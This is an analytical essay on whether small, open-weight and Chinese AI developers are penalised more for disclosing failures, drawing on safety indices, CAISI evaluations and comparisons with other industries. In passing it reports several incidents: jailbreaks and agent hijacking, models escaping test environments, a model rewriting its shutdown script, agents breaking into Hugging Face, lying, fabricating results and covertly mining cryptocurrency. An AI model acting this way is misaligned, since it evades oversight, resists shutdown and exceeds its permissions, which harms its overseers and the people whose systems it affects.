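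Companies also lose marks directly for not answering the institute's survey, because answering is itself an indicator. The five companies that answered took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83, against 0.58 for the four that didn't. But answering the survey probably explains little of this gap, since Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet their overall scores are almost identical. More likely, companies that already have safety policies are more willing to answer questions about them.

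Disclosing bad news seems, if anything, to help a company's grade from the Future of Life Institute. The institute praises Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and ranks Anthropic first partly for transparency. But its panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the voluntary reports that followed. The next edition will be a better test of whether OpenAI loses marks for the incidents or gains them for its reports.

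Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage on one indicator, which measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users). A company that keeps its weights private can screen or refuse fine-tuning requests, while one that publishes them can't stop anyone from fine-tuning the model. An open-weight developer therefore loses marks for releasing weights, whether or not it is frank about the consequences.

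Some of the marks are expensive to earn because they require trials of how much a model helps people do dangerous things, tests by outsiders before release, or rewards for people who find flaws. A small team may be unable to afford these, but it could publish its whistleblowing policy or the standing instructions it gives its model at very little cost. Answering the survey's 34 questions might take a few staff several days. Lack of money also can't explain xAI's grade.

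The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, provides better evidence on whether small teams can be open about their models. It scores companies out of 100 for what they reveal about matters such as training data, risks and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 a year earlier to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Two small companies that sell AI to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored higher than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

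Small companies can therefore produce the documents, at least when business customers want to see them. Midjourney, another small company, sells mostly to individuals and tied for last place. Developers that publish their models' weights aren't necessarily open about other things. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release open weights, and all scored below average.

The index's researchers suggest that members of the Frontier Model Forum, who scored in the middle, want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, ratings mainly push large companies to avoid the lowest scores. Neither index measures whether a company loses customers or investors because of a poor grade. A little-known lab may not care about its grade, and many small labs aren't graded.

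### Whose failures get recorded?

A failure is unlikely to damage a developer's reputation if nobody writes about it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. Companies on the paper's list of 16 prominent technology names, which includes Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tesla and Alibaba, had developed or deployed the AI in 35% of the incidents. They were involved in 68% of the incidents where one organisation had both developed and deployed it.

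Large companies also have more users, so these figures don't show that journalists give them more attention. If the companies on the list accounted for half of all AI use, 35% would be surprisingly low. Testing whether coverage follows size would require incident rates per user or per hour of use, which the database doesn't include.

Counting the articles about each incident doesn't solve the problem. The database has between 1 and 58 reports per incident, but a few people submit most of them. One submitter said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Almost all the articles are in English, so the database probably misses many failures at companies that serve other markets.

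If journalists do ignore small labs, the effect on disclosure could go either way. Less coverage makes a hidden failure less likely to come out, which lowers p and favours hiding. But fewer people also notice when a small lab admits a failure, which lowers D. A lab with a dozen business customers might lose one after an honest report and never appear in a newspaper, while the same report from OpenAI would make headlines around the world.

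The database contains very few examples of developers coming forward. Its editors had marked 163 reports as responses to incidents, but most recorded what victims, politicians or other people said. Richards and colleagues found only five official, proactive responses from the developer or deployer. In one, Microsoft discussed its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages on Twitter. In another, the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre published its first "field incident report". None of the companies that responded could easily have denied what had happened, so even these reports show little willingness to reveal a failure that could have stayed secret.

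Harm done with open-weight models may be especially hard to trace to a developer. In 9.4% of incidents, nobody had identified either the developer or the deployer, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues don't say how many of the deepfakes came from open-weight models, but such models are well suited to anonymous misuse because someone who runs one at home leaves no record on the developer's servers. For an open-weight developer, p can therefore be high for flaws, which outsiders can easily find, but low for the harm those flaws cause, since outsiders may never learn which model was involved.

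A randomised experiment could avoid many of the problems with real cases. Researchers could show business customers and investors different versions of one account of an AI failure, varying only the developer's size, whether it had published its weights, and whether it or a journalist had revealed the failure. They could then ask whether each person would still sign a contract or invest. If small developers lost more support than large ones after disclosing the failure themselves, but about as much as large ones after a journalist revealed it, that would be much better evidence for the claim than Character.AI's bankruptcy.

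## Are Chinese and other non-Western developers penalised more?

Chinese AI developers face some penalties that American ones don't. The US government publishes critical tests of their models, several governments bar officials from using DeepSeek's app on government devices, and American trade rules stop US firms from selling technology to some of them. But companies mostly face these penalties because they are Chinese, whether or not they have disclosed a failure. Chinese developers seem to face less public scrutiny at home than American ones do.

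### When a penalty for nationality affects disclosure

A ban that wasn't a response to an admission isn't part of the disclosure penalty (D), so it can't influence the choice between disclosing and hiding. Suppose a Chinese lab faces a D of 20, a concealment penalty (H) of 60 and a discovery probability (p) of 0.5. It discloses, because 20 is less than the expected penalty for hiding, which is 30 (0.5 × 60). A foreign ban that adds 30 whether the lab discloses or hides would raise the totals to 50 and 60, and the lab would still disclose.

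A possible ban affects the lab's choice if disclosure makes the ban more likely. Suppose the lab would lose 100 from a ban, which has a 30% chance of happening. If admitting the failure would raise that chance to 50%, D rises from 20 to 40. The expected loss from hiding is still 30, so the lab hides the failure. But governments might react even more strongly to a failure exposed by someone else. If exposure would raise the chance of a ban to 60%, H rises from 60 to 90 and the expected loss from hiding rises to 45, so disclosure is again the better choice for the lab.

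The claim about unequal penalties therefore needs evidence that governments use Chinese companies' own admissions as grounds for treating them harshly, not just evidence of harsh treatment. An existing ban may even make a developer more candid, because admitting a failure can't drive away customers it has already lost.

### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. When it released its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, CAISI said that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of China's most advanced models. CAISI must also assess American systems, but the instruction to publish concerns Chinese ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous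 and shortsighted".

CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then returned to DeepSeek to evaluate its V4 Pro model (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and hijacking means feeding an agent malicious instructions, for example in an email it reads.

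| Published | Chinese model | American models in the comparison | A harsh finding | A kinder finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Highly censored in Chinese | The most capable Chinese model when it came out |
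| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American leaders | Cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven tests |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several, including Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Never refused to develop software exploits in an agentic test | Probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Unnamed | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks | Much less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American models |

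Chinese developers may lose foreign customers because of these reports, but CAISI wasn't responding to anything the developers had admitted. Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI recorded the gaps and ran the tests itself, so Z.ai's silence didn't protect it. For a flaw that CAISI tests for in a downloadable model, p is close to 1. A developer that expects such a test has little reason to hide the flaw, however hostile it thinks CAISI is.

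Flattering claims are riskier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at eight months and published a comparison of the two sets of results.

Differences between the models explain at least part of the criticism. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions, which is a good reason to warn users wherever the model was developed. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 did better on the hijacking tests.

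The test set-up somewhat disadvantaged open-weight models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters switched on. Filters can make a large difference. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

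Testing an open-weight model without filters is reasonable because anyone who downloads it can run it that way. Developers also can't withdraw released weights, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. A government might therefore treat open-weight models more strictly even if it didn't care where they came from.

The reports don't seem to have deterred Z.ai's investors. According to CAISI, the company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion in mid-July, shortly after the GLM-5.2 evaluation. The US government was already restricting exports to the company by then. Investors in Hong Kong may care less than American customers about the US government's opinion.

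### The anonymous American models

In the July test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI named the two Chinese models but not the leading American ones. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (South China Morning Post) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the unnamed American models averaged 76.2%. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

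The highest level on ExploitBench is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did it in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

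CAISI doesn't usually grant this anonymity. Its report on GLM-5.2, dated two weeks earlier, named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when giving their scores. It is unclear whether the anonymity helped the American developers. It spared them headlines about how well their models could hack, but some might have welcomed the publicity.

According to the report, Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks. The tests couldn't show how the American models would have compared, because the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. A reader who skips the method could conclude that only the Chinese model was willing to help hackers.

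### How governments test American models

The US government has also published unflattering results about American models. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and its British counterpart reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. They had tested the model before its release. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

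These tests took place under voluntary agreements with the developers. Such cooperation gives a company time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and CAISI described flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI had fixed them within one business day of receiving the report, so the news was about a successful collaboration, even though the flaws were serious. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek later the same month.

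This is some evidence of unequal treatment. An American developer can tell CAISI about a weakness and expect help, while a Chinese developer has good reason to doubt that it would get the same response. But the difference may come from the agreements rather than from nationality. If an American company refused to cooperate, the government might also publish its flaws without telling it first.

UK AISI has also named American models, identifying GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the models behind the agents that took unauthorized actions in its July trials. Comparing everything that both institutes have found and published would be more informative than individual reports, but outsiders can't do this because they don't know how many private tests of American models produced bad results.

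### Kimi K3's escape from a test

In August 2026 the American cybersecurity company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped a UK AISI test environment. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, said that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model".

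An outside company, not Moonshot, disclosed this failure, and Moonshot had not commented when the story appeared. Any loss to Moonshot is therefore evidence about the penalty for an exposed failure, not about D.

The reported reaction was also mild compared with what happened to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI within two weeks, and California later sued it. But that attack had a victim and lasted for days, so nationality is not needed to explain the difference. The six reports that OpenAI published in September are a closer comparison, since they cover agents that secretly exchanged answers inside the company's own systems. OpenAI received unflattering news coverage for them, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3's escape. Bloomberg grouped Moonshot with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the latest company with an escaped model.

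Americans were arguing about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models before anyone reported the escape. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described the dispute the next day. The escape became public ten days later and may have given supporters of a ban another argument.

### Bans on DeepSeek

The bans on DeepSeek also had little to do with disclosed failures. Officials mainly worried that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what the app told them. Texas barred the app from state government devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Taiwan, Australia, New York and Virginia introduced similar rules within weeks.

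DeepSeek did have a security failure in the same week. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, exposing more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted it. But the worries about Chinese access to data would have applied even if DeepSeek's security had been perfect.

The closest case to a ban caused by a company's own disclosure involved DeepSeek's privacy policy, which critics repeatedly quoted because it said the company stored personal data on servers in China. The policy was an ordinary legal notice, not a report of a failure, but it shows that opponents can use a Chinese company's openness as evidence against it. Omitting the statement would hardly have helped, since DeepSeek was widely known to be based in China.

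The French developer Mistral releases open weights, like DeepSeek, and received an even lower grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet it has faced no comparable wave of bans. Neither poor safety practices nor open weights can therefore explain the bans on DeepSeek.

Other countries treated Chinese and American companies more alike. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, but it had done much the same to ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI made changes and was able to restore its service after about four weeks. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, which is unlikely to have helped its case. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices.

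The closest example of a regulator reacting to a Chinese developer's admission of fault comes from South Korea. In February 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to the country's data protection law, and it suspended new downloads on the regulator's advice. The app returned to South Korean app stores in late April. The regulator was already asking questions, so the admission wasn't really voluntary. Still, a suspension of about two months doesn't suggest a large D.

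### The House committees' report

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen compare these models with DJI's drones and with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. A Chinese developer that reads this may conclude that the US will eventually shut it out whatever it does.

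The committees' five main findings are that:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- The models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.
- Chinese developers built much of their apparent progress on abilities extracted from American models.
- The Chinese state promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on them.
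- The risks are growing, and the models may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

None of these is a complaint about a failure that a Chinese developer reported. The last one could still discourage disclosure indirectly. If officials believe that ordinary tests can't show a Chinese model to be safe, a developer will gain little trust by publishing good results, so it has less reason to publish results of any kind.

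The chairmen support their warning about cyberattacks with evidence from outsiders. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to news reports, whoever broke into several South Korean banks used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Z.ai gained nothing by leaving the discovery of its model's hacking ability to a rival, because the committees got the evidence without an announcement from Z.ai.

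The investigation also put pressure on customers. The committees asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Other companies may now avoid Chinese models to escape similar scrutiny. That would hurt Chinese developers that disclose their failures and those that conceal them equally.

Export controls work in the same way. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what American firms can sell to the companies on it. Officials put it there in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, not for an AI failure. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes such listings and export controls as the main grievance of people in China's AI sector. Several wanted the US to remove companies from the list as a sign of goodwill. If disclosing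 a failure made removal less likely, this could add a great deal to D, but nothing in these cases shows that it does.

### Scrutiny inside China

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents about AI agents powered by Chinese models and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described agents deceiving people, copying themselves or testing their limits. In one experiment, agents lied about their abilities to win a simulated business contract, and kept lying when told to try again. In another, agents that failed at a task made up results and files to hide the failure.

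But the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), says the review found no evidence of such an agent independently escaping to the wider internet or evading shutdown. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke bad behaviour. Kimi K3's escape doesn't necessarily contradict the review's finding, since a model can leave a test environment without reaching the wider internet.

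The lack of known escapes has at least three possible explanations. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese models may not yet be advanced enough. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that incidents "might not be publicly reported". The companies may also have missed them, as OpenAI did for days in the Hugging Face case.

Reuters also found that Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny than American ones and less pressure from whistleblowing employees. This counts against the idea that they are penalized more, at least at home. But less scrutiny lowers p as well as D, as it does for small labs that journalists ignore, and the lower p can matter more. Suppose a Chinese lab has a D of 10, half the incumbent's, and an H of 60. If journalists and whistleblowers are so scarce that p is 0.1, the expected penalty for hiding is 6, which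 is less than the 10 for disclosing, so the lab hides. It would then be more secretive than an American company despite facing a smaller penalty for disclosure.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

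The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look more secretive than they are about their main models. They averaged 95 releases each, so the count must include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. The period also starts in 2021, before safety reports were common. Without the same count for American companies, the figure can't show how much the two groups differ. It does suggest that silence has been normal for these developers since long before the American evaluations and bans began.

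Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". The newsletter ChinAI reports this remark in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which also describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

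In July 2025 CAICT released safety ratings for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its best rating. It anonymised most of the detailed results, so customers can't tell which two models did worst. In another result, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

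Anonymity makes it safer for developers to take part, and they still learn about their models' flaws. But customers who know only that two of the 15 models are high risk must treat each one as having a 13% chance of being among them. Anonymity therefore denies credit to the developers of safe models and reduces the penalty for the developers of high-risk ones. CAICT does make exceptions, and it named DeepSeek R1 when it reported that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories.

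A Chinese institute therefore treats DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai more gently than an American one does. Each government is probably less keen to embarrass its own companies than its rival's.

### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

A Chinese company can get into trouble at home for telling foreigners about a flaw before telling its own government. On 24 November 2021, Alibaba Cloud's security team reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The team followed normal procedure by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j.

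China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned about the flaw from others on 9 December, 15 days later. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

Rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to the ministry within two days. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, so whether the duty applied is debatable. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the one that makes the product. Telling Apache was therefore legal, but warning an American competitor that used Log4j would not have been.

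The ministry penalized Alibaba Cloud for failing to report to the state, so the suspension counts toward H. It gives Chinese companies a reason to report promptly to the ministry and to be careful about what they tell anyone else. If the same attitude extends to AI failures, foreign researchers will hear little from Chinese labs even when the labs report everything they should at home. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a channel for AI incidents between the US and Chinese governments, agreed in September 2026. That channel may help with this problem.

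The case is also limited as evidence about AI developers. Alibaba reported a flaw in someone else's software, not a failure of its own. The suspension did not include a fine, and Alibaba is large enough to do without a government partnership for six months.

### Chinese developers that disclosed failures

Some Chinese developers have published bad news about their own models despite the American bans and evaluations. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

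Moonshot admitted that the new model was far better at hacking than the old one, even after the company's precautions. It published the weights twelve days after the model's release. The announcement may have helped Moonshot's reputation for responsibility, and it showed customers how capable the model was. But it came three months after the argument over banning Kimi K3, so fear of a ban evidently didn't stop Moonshot from publishing a number that supporters of a ban could use.

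Alibaba researchers described a more alarming failure in *Let It Flow*, a technical report first posted in December 2025. While they were training an agent called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from their servers. The researchers concluded that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either. This appears to conflict with the Reuters finding that no Chinese-powered agent had escaped to the wider internet, though a connection to one outside address may not count as an escape.

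The episode took up a short passage in a long paper about training methods and attracted little attention abroad until March 2026. Anyone counting incident notices would have missed it. Chinese developers may disclose more failures in technical papers than Western observers notice, especially when the papers are in Chinese.

In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that its new model, M4, could combine several software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences as a result. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, presented this as responsible behaviour, so the disclosure brought praise from official media at home. The announcement was also partly an advertisement, since MiniMax said that M4 had broken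 modern encryption schemes. Admitting to a failure that made the model look weak would have been a better sign of candour.

DeepSeek published a policy on serious risks the same month, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it sorts unreleased models into three levels for each risk:

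- **L1** models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek can release them after the usual safety tests.
- **L2** models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need extra analysis and approval.
- **L3** models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety, and it must keep an internal record of the decision.

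Before DeepSeek openly releases any model, it will test the model without the filters it uses online. This should help it find more failures before release, but outsiders won't learn about them from an internal record. The policy appeared about a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script. DeepSeek must have started work on a 12-page policy and a new ethics committee before the report came out, so the report probably affected the timing at most.

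These four companies' disclosures suggest that the prospect of harsh treatment abroad doesn't prevent all disclosure. They are weak evidence about how Chinese developers treat failures that are merely embarrassing, because nobody knows how many failures the companies kept secret, and Moonshot and MiniMax chose disclosures that also showed off their models.

### India, South Korea and the Gulf

There is little evidence about developers in other non-Western countries. Several Indian companies are building language models, but there is no well-documented case of one being penalised for disclosing a serious failure.

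South Korea allows a closer comparison because its data protection authority has fined both a small local company and OpenAI. In 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, a start-up, 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for misusing people's private messages to build a chatbot called Lee Luda. In 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $3,000) after a leak exposed the data of 687 South Korean users. The start-up's fine was almost 30 times larger, but its offence involved about 600,000 people, nearly 900 times as many as OpenAI's leak. South Korea is a close American ally, so Scatter Lab is a better example of a small developer than of a non-Western one.

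The best-known case in the Gulf is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials worried about its ties to China, and it got a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024 after agreeing to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 hadn't disclosed an AI failure, but its case suggests that American officials distrust China rather than non-Western developers in general. What happens to DeepSeek may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen to a lab in Bangalore or Abu Dhabi.

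## In medicine, software and transport, who is punished more for the same failure?

Researchers have compared penalties more carefully in other industries than in AI, and have found two opposite patterns. Sometimes outsiders lose more after the same failure. For example, female surgeons lose more referrals than male surgeons when a patient dies, and small software companies lose more of their market value than large ones when a flaw becomes public. But among American car makers that recalled defective cars, the most respected lost the most.

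### A patient's death

Surgeons depend on other doctors to send them patients, so a doctor's referrals roughly show how good that doctor thinks a surgeon is. In *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, Sarsons (2017) used referrals to study what happens after a surgeon's patient dies. She used 2008 to 2012 records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to make 7,757 matches between male and female surgeons. The matched surgeons had done the same or a very similar operation on similar patients, and each patient had died within a week. The surgeons also had similar experience and had received similar numbers of referrals from the doctor who sent the patient.

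Before the death, the men and women each received about 0.65 referrals per quarter from that doctor. Afterwards, referrals to the women fell by 0.22 per quarter, or 34%, while referrals to the men rose by 0.10. But the men's referrals had already been growing, and would have grown faster if the patient had lived. Compared with similar surgeons whose patients survived, the men lost 0.22 referrals per quarter and the women lost 0.6. Sarsons estimates that doctors treated a woman who had lost one patient about as harshly as a man who had lost three.

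When a very high-risk patient unexpectedly did well, referrals to male surgeons doubled, but referrals to female surgeons rose by only 70%.

Sarsons tested several innocent explanations for why doctors were more forgiving of men. Differences in patients' health could explain it only if the men's patients were drastically sicker in ways the records didn't capture. A death also didn't predict more future deaths for women than for men. And the women don't seem to have lost confidence and turned patients away, because doctors outside the referring doctor's practice sent them as many patients as before.

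A woman's failure also hurt other women, which seems especially relevant to AI developers. After a patient died under a female surgeon, the referring doctor sent a 53% smaller share of new referrals to other women in the same specialty. A death under a man had no such effect on other men, and a woman's success brought other women no measurable benefit. If customers think about Chinese labs in this way, Moonshot could lose business when DeepSeek admits a failure, while a careful release by Moonshot would do little for DeepSeek.

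Second, the gap between male and female surgeons was mainly among doctors who had only just started working with the surgeon. It disappeared once a woman had performed about 22 successful operations for the same doctor in the previous year. A small lab with a few loyal customers may therefore be able to admit a failure to them safely, even if the same admission would scare off new customers.

I know of no direct replication of Sarsons's result, but Madanay, Bundorf and Ubel (2025), in *Physician Gender and Patient Perceptions of Interpersonal and Technical Skills*, tested a similar idea with 345,053 online reviews of American doctors. They trained a language model to recognise whether each review praised or criticised the doctor's competence. Among surgeons whose competence a patient had criticised, women's odds of still getting four or five stars were a third lower than men's. Patients rewarded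 men and women equally when they praised a surgeon's competence, so the study supports only the part of Sarsons's result that concerns failure. Reviews that criticise a surgeon's competence may also describe mistakes of very different seriousness.

### Doctors reported to their regulator

British employers can refer a doctor to the General Medical Council, which regulates the profession. Between 2012 and 2017 they referred 1.1% of doctors from ethnic minorities and 0.5% of white doctors. They also referred 1.2% of doctors who had qualified abroad, compared with 0.5% of UK graduates. But these are rates per doctor, not per mistake, so they can't show whether employers punished the same mistake differently.

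The GMC asked two researchers, Doyin Atewologun and Roger Kline, to find the cause. For their report *Fair to refer?* (2019) they spoke to more than 260 people, including doctors, managers and employers. They concluded that some groups of doctors were "outsiders" at work. These doctors often had a poor induction and worked in isolation. Some managers also avoided difficult conversations with doctors of a different ethnicity, so the doctors didn't hear about a problem while it was still easy to fix.

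*What Supports Fairness in Managing Concerns and Employer Referrals of Doctors* (Buxton, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), a later study for the GMC, reached a similar conclusion. It attributes the gap to long-standing workplace conditions rather than to different treatment at the point of referral. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Buxton and colleagues interviewed 21 of the senior doctors who make the referrals, and these doctors have an obvious interest in describing their decisions as fair. Only 106 of 1,177 organisations answered the survey, half of them incompletely.

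The gap has also narrowed. According to the GMC, the share of employers with signs of excess referrals fell from 5.6% in 2016–2020 to 2.9% in its latest figures.

If the two reports are right, outsiders can suffer more under the same rules because insiders get more chances to settle a problem informally. Something like this may happen in AI. OpenAI could fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent before the public heard about them, but a lab with no government contacts may first hear about a flaw when the testers publish it.

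### Software vendors' share prices

Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, studied a situation closer to an AI developer's. For 147 announcements of security flaws at 18 listed software vendors, they compared the vendor's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6% of its value around the time of the announcement. The loss was larger for small vendors, for vendors in competitive markets, for severe flaws, and when the vendor had no patch ready.

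The effect of a missing patch could make disclosure more expensive for open-weight developers, who can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

According to a summary of Telang and Wattal's earlier work, *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, vendors lost no more market value when a third party announced a flaw than when they announced it themselves. In the terms of the earlier model, the disclosure penalty (D) was about the same as the concealment penalty (H). A vendor would then gain by hiding a flaw whenever it had any chance of escaping discovery. For example, if D and H are both 20 and the chance of discovery is 90%, hiding the flaw carries an expected penalty of 18, compared with 20 for disclosing it.

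This result doesn't depend on the vendor's size. If small vendors' larger losses are the same whoever makes the announcement, those losses give them no extra reason to hide failures. Telang and Wattal's results therefore support the first part of the claim, that penalties differ, but not the conclusion that small vendors will be more secretive.

An outsider's announcement also doesn't usually reveal whether the vendor already knew about the flaw, so it isn't quite the same as getting caught. If emails later showed that the vendor had hidden the flaw for a year, H might be much larger.

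The sample is also a limited guide to AI because even its small vendors were publicly traded, and few small AI labs are. A private lab has no daily share price, so it might not learn how much an admission has lowered its value until it next tries to raise money.

### Blame for the 737 MAX crashes

People often decide whom to blame before investigators finish. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing didn't tell pilots the software existed until after the first crash.

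Some Americans mainly blamed the pilots. In a report published by Leeham News (2019), two pilots at a major US airline called pilot error the largest contributing factor in both crashes. They ranked Boeing's failure to give regulators and airlines critical information about MCAS second in the Lion Air crash. Gates reported in The Seattle Times that institutional investors with large holdings in Boeing had commissioned and paid for the report. Its main points soon reached Congress, where Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. He said the early accident reports added to his concerns about training in other countries.

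Six months after regulators grounded the plane, The Independent's *Boeing 737 Max* reported that a pilot turned writer still blamed poor training and airmanship.

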